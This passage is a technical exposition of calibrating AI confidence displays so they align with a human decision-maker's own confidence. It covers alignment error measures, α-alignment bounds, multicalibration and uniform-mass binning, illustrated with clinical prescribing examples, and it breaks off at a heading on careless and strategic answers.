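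The 2025 card game by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez is a better test of how much accuracy people lose by keeping to monotone rules, because its AI was calibrated by design and the experimenters deliberately biased the cards that participants saw. The loss would still have been small, and the game's design suggests why. Each displayed probability a belonged to two kinds of pile, whose shares of red cards were equally far above and below a. When a was 3/13 or less, neither share could reach one half, so black was the better guess for both kinds. When a was 10/13 or more, red was the better guess for both. So at six of the twelve displayed values, a reversal between the two kinds of pile could not change the best guess.

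Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2026) analysed data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. At a given level of human confidence, Y = 1 mostly became more frequent as AI confidence rose. The clear exception was the task of guessing people's incomes from census data. This is some reassurance that severe reversals are not the norm, although the AIs in the four earlier tasks were not perfectly calibrated, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The finding also covers only changes in AI confidence. A check of this kind would miss the conflict at 0.5 in the three-level example, which is between two levels of human confidence at the same displayed AI confidence.

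## Alignment between AI confidence and human confidence

In the three-level example, monotone rules fall short because the infection rate drops at some points where confidence rises. Alignment excludes such drops. AI confidence is perfectly aligned with human confidence if, for all h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′).

The definition of monotone reliance covers the same pairs, including those in which only one confidence changes. The infection rate must not fall as the doctor's confidence rises among patients with the same displayed value, or as the displayed value rises among patients for whom her confidence is the same. The three-level example violates both requirements, because the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2 between cells (2,2) and (3,2) and again between (3,1) and (3,2).

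A user with monotone reliance behaves as if the chance that Y = 1 never falls when either the AI's confidence or their own rises and the other stays the same, and under perfect alignment this is true.

Perfect alignment also makes the best rule monotone, whatever the user's stakes. If the best rule is to prescribe at some pair of confidences, the chance of infection there is above the action threshold c. With perfect alignment, it is also above c at every pair where both confidences are at least as high, so the best rule prescribes there too. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez state this as a corollary of their main positive result. Corvelo Benz and colleagues put it in terms of cut-offs, where the best rule at each level of human confidence is to act only above a certain displayed value.

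The converse also holds. If the chance is lower at a higher pair than at a lower one, every monotone rule is suboptimal for doctors whose thresholds lie between the two values. A monotone rule is therefore best at every threshold exactly when alignment is perfect. For a single doctor with a known threshold c, a monotone rule can be best without perfect alignment, since a reversal on one side of c does no harm. But a developer rarely knows the stakes of everyone who will use the software.

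### Two measures of misalignment

The maximum alignment error, or MAE, is the largest violation of the condition:

MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) − P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′)], over all h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Each cell also counts as a pair with itself, so the MAE is never negative, and it is zero exactly when alignment is perfect. In the three-level example, the six occupied cells form 20 such pairs, including the six self-pairs. The rate falls in two of them, by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in both, so the MAE is 0.6.

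The expected alignment error, or EAE, is the average violation over the same pairs, with a pair in the right order counting as zero:

EAE = (1/N) · Σ [P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) − P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′)]₊,

where N is the number of pairs and [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.6)/20 = 0.06.

This is how Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define the EAE in their card-game study. Corvelo Benz and colleagues instead divide the sum by the number of human levels times the number of displayed values. In the example, that product is 9, which gives an EAE of 0.13. With four human levels and ten displayed values, all in use, there are 550 pairs but the product is only 40, so the second definition gives an EAE almost fourteen times as large for the same data. EAE values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

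The EAE counts a pair of cells with ten patients each as much as a pair with a thousand each, so despite its name it is not an expectation over patients. The MAE ignores numbers of patients too, and it tends to be too high in small samples. If two cells have the same true infection rate of 0.5 and 25 patients each, their observed rates will differ by about 0.11 on average. The measured MAE is the largest of many such differences, so even a perfectly aligned AI will usually appear somewhat misaligned.

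Neither measure accounts for the action threshold. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 adds more to both measures than a fall from 0.55 to 0.45, but only the smaller fall would change the decision of a doctor whose threshold is 0.5.

### α-alignment

No developer can expect perfect alignment from finite data. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore define an approximate version, α-alignment, which relaxes the condition in two ways. At each level of human confidence, one may leave out up to a share α/2 of the cases. Among the remaining cases, the chance of Y = 1 may fall by at most α between a lower pair and a higher one:

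P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) − P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′) ≤ α for all h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

When α = 0, no cases may be left out and the alignment is perfect. If the maximum alignment error (MAE) is at most α, the AI is α-aligned without leaving out any cases.

The exemption matters for rare combinations of the doctor's confidence and the software's. Suppose the doctor's confidence is low for 1,000 patients. The software displays 0.60 for many of them, of whom 30% have the infection, and 0.90 for only eight, of whom one has it. The infection rate falls from 30% to 12.5% as the displayed confidence rises, which is a larger drop than α = 0.05 allows. But that α also lets the developer leave out 25 of the 1,000 patients, and leaving out the eight removes the violation. This is sensible because eight patients are too few to estimate the true rate at 0.90 well, and no method of adjusting the software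 could guarantee the right order with so few.

α-alignment gives no guarantee for the eight patients. The doctor and the software disagree most strongly about them, so they may be the patients for whom she most needs to know which to believe. Even a small α is no reason to feel reassured about unusual patients, because it describes only the majority.

In the three-level example, the exemption does not lower the smallest possible α, which is 0.6, the same as the MAE. Leaving out cell (3,2) would remove both violations, but that cell contains a third of the patients at the high level, and even α = 0.6 allows only 30% to be left out. Leaving out only some of the cell's patients does not change its rate if they all have the same chance of infection.

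### How close a monotone rule can come

Theorem 5 in the 2023 paper by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez turns α-alignment into a guarantee about decisions. If the AI confidence is α-aligned with the human confidence, there is a monotone rule whose expected utility falls short of the best rule that uses H and B by at most

α · [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 3/2 · (u(0,0) − u(1,0))].

The first difference is the gain from acting when Y = 1, and the second is the loss from acting when Y = 0. For the antibiotic, these are 30 and 10 points, so the shortfall is at most 45α. With α = 0.05, that is 2.25 points per patient.

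The proof starts from the best rule, which acts in every cell where the chance of Y = 1 is above c, and makes it monotone by adding every cell that is at least as high in both confidences as one of these. The new rule acts wherever the best rule does, so its only mistakes are in the added cells. Under α-alignment, moving to a cell that is at least as high in both confidences lowers the chance of Y = 1 by at most α, so the chance in each added cell is above c − α. Acting on a case whose chance is below c by some amount loses (gain + cost) times that amount, so the average loss is at most α · (gain + cost).

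The cases left out make up at most a share α/2 of all cases, and acting needlessly on one of them loses at most the full cost, which adds α/2 · cost to the bound. The total is α · (gain + 3/2 · cost), as in the theorem.

In the three-level example, the chance is above c = 0.5 in cells (3,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The construction adds only (3,2), which has the same human level as (3,1) but a higher displayed value. The result is the best monotone rule from the earlier table, with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for the best rule overall.

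The bound is far larger than the actual loss, which is 0.1. When a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the gain and the cost are both 1, so the bound is 2.5α. At α = 0.6, the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because accuracy cannot fall by more than 1.

Three assumptions in the proof explain the difference. The proof allows for left-out cases, which contribute 0.3 to the bound, but the example has none, so 1.2 remains. It also allows the chance in the added cells to be as much as 0.6 below the threshold. In (3,2) it is only 0.3 below, which halves the 1.2 to 0.6. Finally, the proof allows for all patients being in added cells, but (3,2) contains only one in six, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.1.

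For accuracy, the bound adds information only if α is below 0.2. Always acting and never acting are both monotone rules, and one of them is right at least half the time. Some monotone rule therefore has accuracy within 0.5 of the best rule's, whatever the alignment.

A small change to the construction lowers the bound for accuracy from 2.5α to 1.5α. If the rule starts only from cells whose chance is above c + α/2, it may wrongly omit cells up to α/2 above the threshold, but the cells it wrongly includes are now at most α/2 below it. At α = 0.6, the new bound is 0.9, which is still too large to be informative.

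Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later summarised the theory as showing that the gap between the best rule and what a rational user can achieve is "proportional" to the MAE, which overstates the result. The theorem gives an upper bound on the gap that is proportional to α, but the gap itself need not be. In the three-level example, the gap is 0.1 when c = 0.5 and zero for a doctor whose threshold is below 0.2, although the MAE is 0.6 in both cases. A low alignment error is therefore good evidence that monotone rules can do well, but a high one is only weak evidence that they cannot.

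### Alignment without calibration

The theorem does not require the AI to be calibrated, because alignment depends only on the order of the displayed values. The developer could square every probability, or relabel the values in any other way that doesn't reorder or merge them, without affecting alignment. Only the order matters for the doctor's confidence too, so she can express it as "low", "medium" or "high" without anyone knowing what probabilities these words stand for.

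Suppose the software in the three-level example takes the doctor's confidence into account and displays the true rate of each cell, 0.2 or 0.8. It is then calibrated and perfectly aligned. If the developer relabels 0.2 as 0.05 and 0.8 as 0.95, the software is still perfectly aligned, but it is overconfident in both directions.

This would mislead a doctor who is considering a drastic treatment and has a threshold of 0.9, perhaps because the treatment gains 1 point for a patient who has the disease and loses 9 points for one who does not. She treats patients when the software displays 0.95, but only 80% of these patients have the disease, so the average result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point per patient. If the software had displayed 0.8, she would not have treated them, and the average result would have been 0.

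Theorem 5 still holds here, because her best rule is never to treat, which is monotone. But she cannot tell this from the display. Doctors with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 would make the opposite mistake and withhold a treatment they should give. Doctors with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 would not notice any difference.

The three-level example with its original display is the reverse case, because the AI's confidence is calibrated but badly misaligned with the human's. Neither property implies the other, and measuring one gives little information about the other. In the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez gave three groups the same AI, and the least aligned group had the smallest measured calibration error.

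Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the combination of alignment and calibration "aligned calibration". Alignment ensures that some monotone decision rule is good, and calibration ensures that the AI's displayed confidence is right on average.

### What aligned calibration leaves to the user

Even when both properties hold, the doctor cannot decide just by comparing the displayed value with her threshold. In the antibiotic example, the software displays 0.10 for 200 patients and 0.40 for the other 100. The table adds the doctor's confidence and shows how many patients have the infection.

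| Doctor's confidence | Software displays 0.10 | Software displays 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 of 150 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| High | 14 of 50 (28%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

The software is still calibrated and is also perfectly aligned, because the rate rises along each row and down each column. With her threshold of 0.25, a doctor who relies only on the display prescribes only when it shows 0.40 and gains 600 points. The best rule is to prescribe whenever her own confidence is high, even if the display shows 0.10, and never when her confidence is low. This gains 900 points from the patients at 0.40 and 14 × 30 − 36 × 10 = 60 from those at 0.10, for a total of 960.

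The best rule is monotone, as the theory implies, but its cut-offs on the displayed value are not 0.25, and they differ between the two levels of the doctor's confidence. To find them, she needs either the infection rates in the table or enough experience to work them out. The theorem guarantees that a good monotone rule exists, but it does not identify the rule or show that a user will find it. Conditional calibration would remove this difficulty, because the displayed value would then be the correct probability at each level of her confidence.

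### Alignment without information

An AI can be calibrated and perfectly aligned and still be useless. Suppose the software in the three-level example displays 0.5 for every patient. It is calibrated because half of all patients have the infection. Since the displayed value never changes, alignment requires only that the infection rate not fall as the doctor's confidence rises. The rates at her three levels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, so the MAE is zero.

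The doctor can now do no better with the software than on her own. Her best rule is to prescribe when her confidence is high, which is right 60% of the time. With the original, misaligned software, she could be right 70% of the time while keeping monotone reliance.

This is consistent with Theorem 5 because the theorem compares a monotone rule with the best rule that uses the same H and B. If the displayed value contains less information, the best rule gets worse too, and the gap can shrink to zero without any improvement in decisions.

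A display that never changes is an extreme case, but simplifying a useful display could do similar damage. Suppose the software merges its two lower values, 0.4 and 0.5. In the merged group, 44% of patients have the infection, so the calibrated display now shows either 0.44 or 0.8. The infection rate in the merged group is 0.2 when the doctor's confidence is low and 0.5 when it is medium or high. When the display shows 0.8, the rate is still 0.8. These rates are in the right order. Merging has removed the misalignment by averaging the reversed cells with their neighbours, but the doctor can no longer tell those cells apart.

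The table compares four versions of the software, all of them calibrated, for the same patients and the same doctor.

| Displayed values | MAE | Accuracy of best rule | Accuracy of best monotone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5 or 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.44 or 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, using the doctor's confidence | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A hospital that chose between these versions by alignment error alone would rank the last three equally and reject the first, even though the first is better than two of them. Corvelo Benz and colleagues recommend models that combine high alignment with good performance. The last column is a better guide to performance here than the software's own accuracy, which is 0.60 for both the first and second versions, because it shows what a doctor with monotone reliance could achieve by combining the display with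 her own confidence.

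## Calibration conditional on the human's confidence

Of the four displays in the three-level example, only the one that used the doctor's own confidence was aligned and still allowed an accuracy of 0.80. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show how a developer can use multicalibration, a method from algorithmic fairness research, to produce such a display from existing software and a set of past cases.

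### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration because calibrated predictions can still be unfair to part of a group. In one example, a bank predicts who will repay a mortgage. People in one community are, on average, unlikely to repay, so the bank's algorithm gives everyone there the same low probability. If that probability matches the community's actual repayment rate, the prediction is calibrated for the community, but the bank turns away the members who would have repaid.

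Multicalibration therefore requires calibration within smaller groups as well. A display is α-calibrated for a group if, after leaving out at most a share α of the group's members, the true rate among the rest is within α of b at every displayed value b. It is α-multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated for each one. The collection can be large and the groups can overlap, but the algorithm's data must be enough to determine who belongs to which group.

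Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use the levels of human confidence as the groups. In the clinic, patients would be grouped by whether the doctor's confidence is low, medium or high. The software cannot infer these groups from the patient's record, because the doctor's confidence depends partly on things that only she knows, so she has to enter it before the software displays a probability. Most decision-support software does not collect the user's confidence, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez present their result as a reason to do so.

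With no error allowed, the requirement becomes conditional calibration:

P(Y = 1 | B = b, H = h) = b

for every displayed value b and level of human confidence h that occur together. The three-level example fails this test in the same way as the mortgage prediction, because the displayed 0.5 covers infection rates of both 0.8 and 0.2.

### From multicalibration to alignment

Theorem 8 of the 2023 paper states that if a display is α/2-multicalibrated over the levels of human confidence, it satisfies α-aligned calibration.

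The proof is short. Take two cells with displayed values b ≤ b′, and set aside the cases that the definition allows one to leave out. The infection rate in the first cell is at most b + α/2, and in the second it is at least b′ − α/2. From the first cell to the second, the rate can therefore fall by at most

(b + α/2) − (b′ − α/2) = α − (b′ − b) ≤ α.

α-alignment also lets the developer leave out a share α/2 of each level, so the exemptions match. Among patients with the same displayed value, the infection rate at each level is within α/2 of that value. The rate among all these patients is an average of the rates at each level, so it is also within α/2 of the displayed value, which gives overall calibration.

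The proof uses the order of the displayed values but not the order of the doctor's confidence levels, so it would still hold if her high confidence usually meant that the patient was healthy. This makes the method robust, but it also shows that multicalibration requires more than alignment does. Alignment allows the infection rate at a given displayed value to rise with the doctor's confidence, whereas conditional calibration requires the rate to be the same at every confidence level.

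Multicalibration is sufficient for alignment but not necessary, as the antibiotic example shows. When the software displayed 0.40, the infection rate was 10% if the doctor's confidence was low and 70% if it was high. The display was perfectly aligned, but it was off by 0.30 at both confidence levels. It was therefore only 0.3-multicalibrated, from which Theorem 8 guarantees only 0.6-alignment.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that algorithms designed for alignment alone would need less data and computation. This is plausible, since such an algorithm would only have to get the order of the rates right. But merging displayed values also gets the order right, and it reduces accuracy, as described earlier.

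### Correcting the display step by step

The first of the two algorithms in the 2023 paper comes from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. It starts with the software's original display and corrects it wherever it is too far off. The developer chooses an interval width λ and a tolerance α′.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ. Group the patients by the doctor's confidence level and by the interval that contains their displayed value.
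2. Skip any group with less than a share α′λ of the patients at its level. There are 1/λ intervals, so the skipped groups contain at most a share α′ of each level.
3. In each remaining group, compare the average displayed value with the infection rate. If they differ by more than α′, add the difference to every displayed value in the group, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Regroup the patients by their new values and repeat until no remaining group is off by more than α′.
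5. Replace all the values in each interval with their average, taken over all levels of human confidence.

In the three-level example, suppose that λ = 0.1 and α′ = 0.05, and that the developer has enough data to know the infection rates. The first round makes these changes:

| Doctor's confidence | Original display | Infection rate | Correction | New display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
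| Medium | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The software now displays 0.2 or 0.8, and the second round changes nothing because each value is correct at every level of the doctor's confidence at which it occurs. If she acts whenever the display is above 0.5, her accuracy is 0.80 in every row. With the original display, the same rule had an overall accuracy of 0.60, and the best monotone rule reached 0.70.

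Real data usually need more rounds, because adding the same amount to every value in a group can spread the group over two intervals, and the two parts may have different infection rates. The process still has to end, because each correction reduces the mean squared error of the display. Removing an average error of d from a group that makes up a share m of all patients lowers the mean squared error by at least m·d². The algorithm corrects only groups that have at least some minimum size and an error above α′, so the number of corrections is limited.

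The same argument explains why multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any set of predictors, some α-multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared error less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the set. Corrections that substantially change a prediction also make it more accurate.

The final display is (α′ + λ)-multicalibrated, where α′ is the tolerance in step 3 and λ allows for the averaging in step 5. To achieve α-aligned calibration through Theorem 8, this sum must be at most α/2, for example with α′ = λ = α/4. Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper shows directly that the display is (2α′ + λ)-aligned, because two groups can each be off by α′ but the interval width λ counts only once. With λ = α/4, α′ can then be 3α/8 instead of α/4.

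The paper's main text recommends these larger values for alignment alone. They seem to be enough for aligned calibration too, because the calibration error is at most α′ + λ = 5α/8 < α.

### Binning each level separately

The second algorithm is simpler. It is a standard calibration method called uniform-mass binning, which the developer runs once for each level of human confidence:

1. Sort the past cases by the doctor's stated confidence.
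2. Within each level, order the cases by the software's original probability and divide them into 1/λ bins with equal numbers of cases.
3. Calculate the infection rate in each bin.
4. For a new patient, find the bin that matches the doctor's confidence and the software's original probability, and display that bin's infection rate.

This works because the groups do not overlap. The doctor has exactly one level of confidence for each patient, so correcting the display at one level cannot affect it at another. If the groups included both "high confidence" and "over 65", some patients would belong to both, and the developer would need the iterative algorithm.

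The number of bins affects how useful the display is. If the developer uses only one bin per confidence level in the three-level example, the software displays 0.2 when the doctor's confidence is low, 0.5 when it is medium and 0.6 when it is high. Conditional calibration holds exactly, but the software only translates her confidence into a probability. The best accuracy is then 0.60, lower than the 0.70 that a monotone rule could reach with the original display.

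With two bins per level, the best accuracy rises to 0.70. The patients at the high level are still a problem, because each of the two bins mixes patients whose infection rate is 0.8 with patients whose rate is 0.2, and both bins display 0.6. Six bins per level separate all the cells and restore the full 0.80. (When many patients have the same original probability, as here, the method adds a tiny random number to each so that it can divide them into equal bins.)

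The iterative algorithm can fail in a similar way if its intervals are too wide. With λ = 0.2, the original values 0.4 and 0.5 fall into the same interval. For patients at the high level, the average of these two values is 0.45, and the average infection rate is 0.5. This difference is within a tolerance of 0.1, so the reversal would remain hidden. Conditional calibration, like alignment, therefore does not guarantee a useful display.

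### How the need for data grows

More bins preserve more information, but each bin needs enough cases for a reliable estimate of its infection rate. Theorem 9 of the 2023 paper states that uniform-mass binning achieves α-aligned calibration with probability at least 1 − ξ if the number of past cases is of the order

(|H| / (α²λγ)) · log(|H| / (λξ)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- |H| is the number of levels of human confidence.
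- α is the alignment and calibration error that the developer will accept.
- λ is the share of a level's cases in each bin, so there are 1/λ bins per level.
- γ is a lower limit on how common each level is. If the rarest level accounts for 5% of patients, γ can be at most 0.05.
- ξ is the accepted risk that the data are unrepresentative and the method misses its target.

An "order" leaves out constant factors, so the formula cannot tell a hospital how many patients it needs. It does show how that number grows. Ignoring the logarithm, which changes slowly, the theorem implies:

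| Change | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Twice as many bins per level | 2 times as many |
| Rarest level half as common | 2 times as many |
| Half the accepted error, same bins | 4 times as many |
| Half the accepted error, twice as many bins | 8 times as many |
| Twice as many levels, all equally common | 4 times as many |

The α² appears because the random error in an estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cases in every bin. The γ appears because the rarest confidence level is the last to get enough cases. If the doctor is highly confident for only one patient in fifty, the developer must collect about fifty cases to get one at that level.

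Doubling the number of equally common levels affects the formula twice, through |H| and because each level becomes half as common. The first effect seems to come from the proof method rather than the problem itself. If the developer collects enough cases to expect twice the required number at the rarest level, then by a standard probability bound every level will almost certainly have enough. Doubling the number of levels then only doubles the total number of cases.

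For the iterative algorithm, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a bound on the data needed that grows with 1/α^(11/2) and 1/γ^(3/2), so halving the accepted error α multiplies it by about 45. The bound is high partly because the algorithm reuses the same data and chooses which groups to examine based on earlier corrections, which makes chance patterns look real. Techniques from differential privacy control this by limiting how much any single case can influence the result. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the iterative algorithm needs more data in practice, but binning has a much better guarantee when there are only a few separate levels of confidence.

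The type of data may be a bigger obstacle than the amount. A hospital's archive contains records and outcomes, but probably not how confident a doctor was before she saw the software's probability, so somebody has to collect that specifically. For their card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 302 people just to supply such data. Binning with four levels and five bins per level reduced the alignment error but didn't eliminate it.

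### The best rule uses only the display

Conditional calibration has a consequence that alignment does not. If the infection rate is b whenever the software displays b, whatever the doctor's confidence, then her confidence provides no further information once she has seen the display. The best rule that uses both confidences is to act when

b > c,

where c is her action threshold. Human confidence does not appear in the rule.

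This restores the main practical advantage of calibration, because the doctor can again set her threshold from the stakes alone. In the antibiotic example, a conditionally calibrated display would show 0.04 or 0.10 when the doctor's confidence is low, and 0.28 or 0.70 when it is high. If she prescribes whenever the displayed value is above 0.25, she gains the full 960 points without learning a separate cut-off for each level of her confidence.

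The rule also works well when conditional calibration is only approximate. Suppose every displayed value is within ε of the true rate at each level of the doctor's confidence. If she treats patients whose rate is in fact below c, it is below by at most ε, and the same holds in the other direction when she fails to treat. Her average loss compared with the best rule is therefore at most

ε · (gain + cost).

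For the antibiotic, an error of 0.025 means a loss of at most 0.025 × 40 = 1 point per patient. The limit from Theorem 5 was 2.25 points for the corresponding α of 0.05, and the doctor still had to find the rule herself.

Her original judgment still contributes to the decision, but now through the displayed number, which the software could not correct without it. The gain also depends on her stating her confidence in the same way as when the developer collected the data.

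For a patient whose original probability was 0.5, the software displays 0.8 if the doctor enters her confidence as "medium" and 0.2 if she enters "high". This is correct, because among such patients her high confidence has usually been mistaken. But if she changed her entry to see what would happen, she might reasonably conclude that the software was broken.

### Counting the same judgment twice

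People who receive advice usually give some weight to their own opinion. This is an error when the display is conditionally calibrated, because the displayed value already accounts for that opinion.

Suppose the doctor in the three-level example expresses her low, medium and high confidence as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the true infection rates at those levels. She then averages her own probability with the corrected display.

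| Doctor's own probability | Corrected display (true rate) | Her average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

If her threshold is 0.5, averaging does no harm, because every average is on the same side of 0.5 as the true rate. If her threshold is 0.75, she treats nobody, although she should treat the half of her patients for whom the software displays 0.8.

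With the antibiotic's threshold of 0.25, she treats two groups that she should leave alone, and gains about 10.3 points per patient instead of 11. The best monotone rule for the uncorrected display gained about 10.7. A doctor who had learned to use the uncorrected display well could therefore do worse if she then averaged her own probability with the corrected one. However, a doctor who averaged with the uncorrected display would have treated everyone and gained only 10 points, so the correction still helps a doctor who always averages.

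Averaging is a monotone rule, so someone who makes this mistake still counts as rational in the sense of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez. Averaging is also often sensible in other settings, such as when a colleague gives a probability without knowing the doctor's opinion. The doctor cannot tell from a displayed 0.2 whether it is based on the record alone or already includes her confidence, so the developer has to tell her, for example with a note beside the number that it takes her answer into account.

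### What "optimal reliance" becomes

Under conditional calibration, the displayed confidence already takes the person's own confidence into account, based on past cases. She therefore doesn't have to judge in each case whether her opinion or the AI's deserves more trust, as discussions of reliance on AI usually assume. If she considers only the two confidences, her optimal policy is to compare the displayed confidence with the threshold c every time.

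This changes how researchers should interpret the usual signs of good reliance. With a conditionally calibrated display, users would be making a mistake if they became less willing to follow it as their own confidence rose, and they could be right never to override it. In the experiment on calibrated reliance described earlier, participants adopted the AI's answer much less often when they were confident in their own, which would normally seem reasonable.

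The corrected three-level example achieves complementarity. The doctor and the software are each right 60% of the time alone, and together they are right 80% of the time. But the software combines their judgments, using the doctor's as an input. If every patient had the same stakes, the software could also apply the threshold, and the doctor would not need to see the probability.

She still has reasons to make the decision herself. For example, the stakes vary between patients, as when one is allergic to penicillin, and neither confidence value reflects this.

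The other reason is that a few levels of confidence cannot capture everything she knows. Like ordinary calibration, conditional calibration holds only on average. Here the average is over all patients with the same displayed value and the same level of her confidence, so calibration can fail for a smaller group that she can recognise. Suppose the software displays 0.2 for 100 patients for whom her confidence is high, and 20 of them have the infection. Ten of the 100 live with someone who has a confirmed infection, and six of these ten are infected. Among the other 90, the rate is about 16%. If her threshold for treatment is 0.25, she should treat the ten even though the software displays 0.2.

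Whether such an exception is justified depends on whether exposure still makes a difference among patients with the same display and the same stated confidence, and she would need many similar cases to find out. She may have chosen "high" for these patients partly because of their exposure at home, in which case the display already reflects some of it. If she overrides the display on a hunch, she again risks counting the same evidence twice.

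Information that arrives after she has stated her confidence is much easier to use. Suppose the software displays 0.2, and then a throat swab comes back positive. If the test is positive for 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others, regardless of the display and her confidence, the result multiplies the odds of infection by 8, from 1/4 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. She should treat the patient. She is not counting any evidence twice, because neither her stated confidence nor the display could have included the result.

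A developer could also let the doctor record more of what she knows, by offering more levels of confidence or adding a box to tick for exposure at home. Multicalibration can treat the ticked cases as another group. The display would then be correct for these patients too, and the doctor would have fewer reasons to override it. However, each added distinction leaves fewer past cases for estimating each rate.

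## What the guarantees require of the human's stated confidence

Under conditional calibration, the software displays the fraction of positives among past cases with the same stated confidence h and the same original probability b₀. For new patients, this number is correct if

P_new(Y = 1 | h, b₀) = P_past(Y = 1 | h, b₀).

For this to hold, the doctor's stated confidence only needs to have the same relation to outcomes as it had in the past cases. She does not have to be accurate, or even honest. If she says "high" whenever she feels unsure, and did the same in the past cases, the display is still correct. If the relation changes only slightly, her loss stays within the earlier limit for approximate conditional calibration.

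### Asking before the display, in a few levels

The doctor has to state her confidence before seeing the displayed probability, because a later answer would partly reflect it. In the three-level example, a patient with an original probability of 0.5 gets a display of 0.8 at "medium" and 0.2 at "high". A doctor who revised her entry to match each display could go back and forth forever. The developer collected only answers given before a display, so only the first display is a correct probability.

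Entering a confidence level takes little time. In the online experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), participants made 120 predictions and rated their confidence in each. They were expected to take 30 minutes, which allows at most 15 seconds per case, including the time to read it. In a clinic, the greater burden is that the doctor must form an opinion about every patient before the software can help, so she can't use it to get through the easy cases faster. But this effort may have a benefit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people rely less blindly on an AI if they have to make an initial decision before they see its advice.

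The number of confidence levels is a compromise between having fewer rates to estimate and distinguishing between different answers. The four levels in the card game came from answers on a scale from 0 to 100. With five bins per level, the developer has 20 rates to estimate. Keeping all 101 possible answers separate would require 505. A coarse scale also reduces the effect of small inconsistencies. If one level runs from 50 to 75, a doctor who would say 62 one day and 66 the next is at the same level both times. But the software treats her 51 and her 74 alike, even if infection is much more common when she says 74.

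### Noisy answers

Suppose the doctor in the three-level example confuses "medium" and "high" at random in one case out of five. Each of these groups then contains some patients who belong in the other:

| Original display | Stated confidence | Infection rate without noise | Infection rate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Medium | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | High | 0.8 | 0.68 |
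| 0.5 | Medium | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | High | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | Medium | – | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | High | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the past data contain the same noise, the software displays the values in the last column and conditional calibration holds. But the display is less informative, and the best accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.72.

The guarantee itself fails if the noise changes. If the developer collected the past data in a careful study, and the doctor makes these mistakes only in her daily work, the software displays 0.8 for groups with a true rate of 0.68, and 0.2 for groups with a true rate of 0.32. This makes no difference to a doctor whose threshold is 0.5, but one with a threshold of 0.75 would treat patients she should not. And when the doctor enters "medium" for a patient with an original probability of 0.8, the software has no past cases on which to base its confidence.

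Corvelo Benz and colleagues warn that noisy answers can also affect tests of alignment. In this example, noise lowers the uncorrected software's maximum alignment error from 0.6 to 0.36, although neither the software nor the doctor's judgment has improved. If she confused the two levels half the time, the error would be zero, and the best accuracy would be only 0.60.

### One correction for many people

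Few developers have enough data to fit a separate correction for each user. In the card game, participants who saw a corrected display received a correction fitted to other people's data. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) similarly used a single curve to convert every participant's stated confidence into a probability of being right.

The same stated confidence can mean different things from different people. Suppose two doctors share the software and each says "high" for 50 patients with the same original probability. The infection is present in 35 of the first doctor's patients and 5 of the second doctor's. The software displays 0.40 for all of them, since 40 of the 100 are infected. Conditional calibration holds for the pool, but the display is off by 0.30 for each doctor. Because 0.40 is above the antibiotic's threshold of 0.25,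 both doctors prescribe it. This is right for the first doctor's patients, but for the second doctor's it scores 45 × 10 − 5 × 30 = 300 points less than no treatment.

Even the guarantee for the pool depends on which doctors are in it. If the first doctor leaves the clinic, the infection rate when the stated confidence is "high" drops to 10%, but the software keeps displaying 0.40 until the developer updates it.

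Multicalibration can solve this problem by treating each combination of doctor and confidence level as a group. But 20 doctors with four levels each make 80 groups, so the developer needs roughly 20 times as many cases. A reasonable compromise is to start with the pooled correction and give more weight to each doctor's own record as it grows.

### Careless and strategic answers

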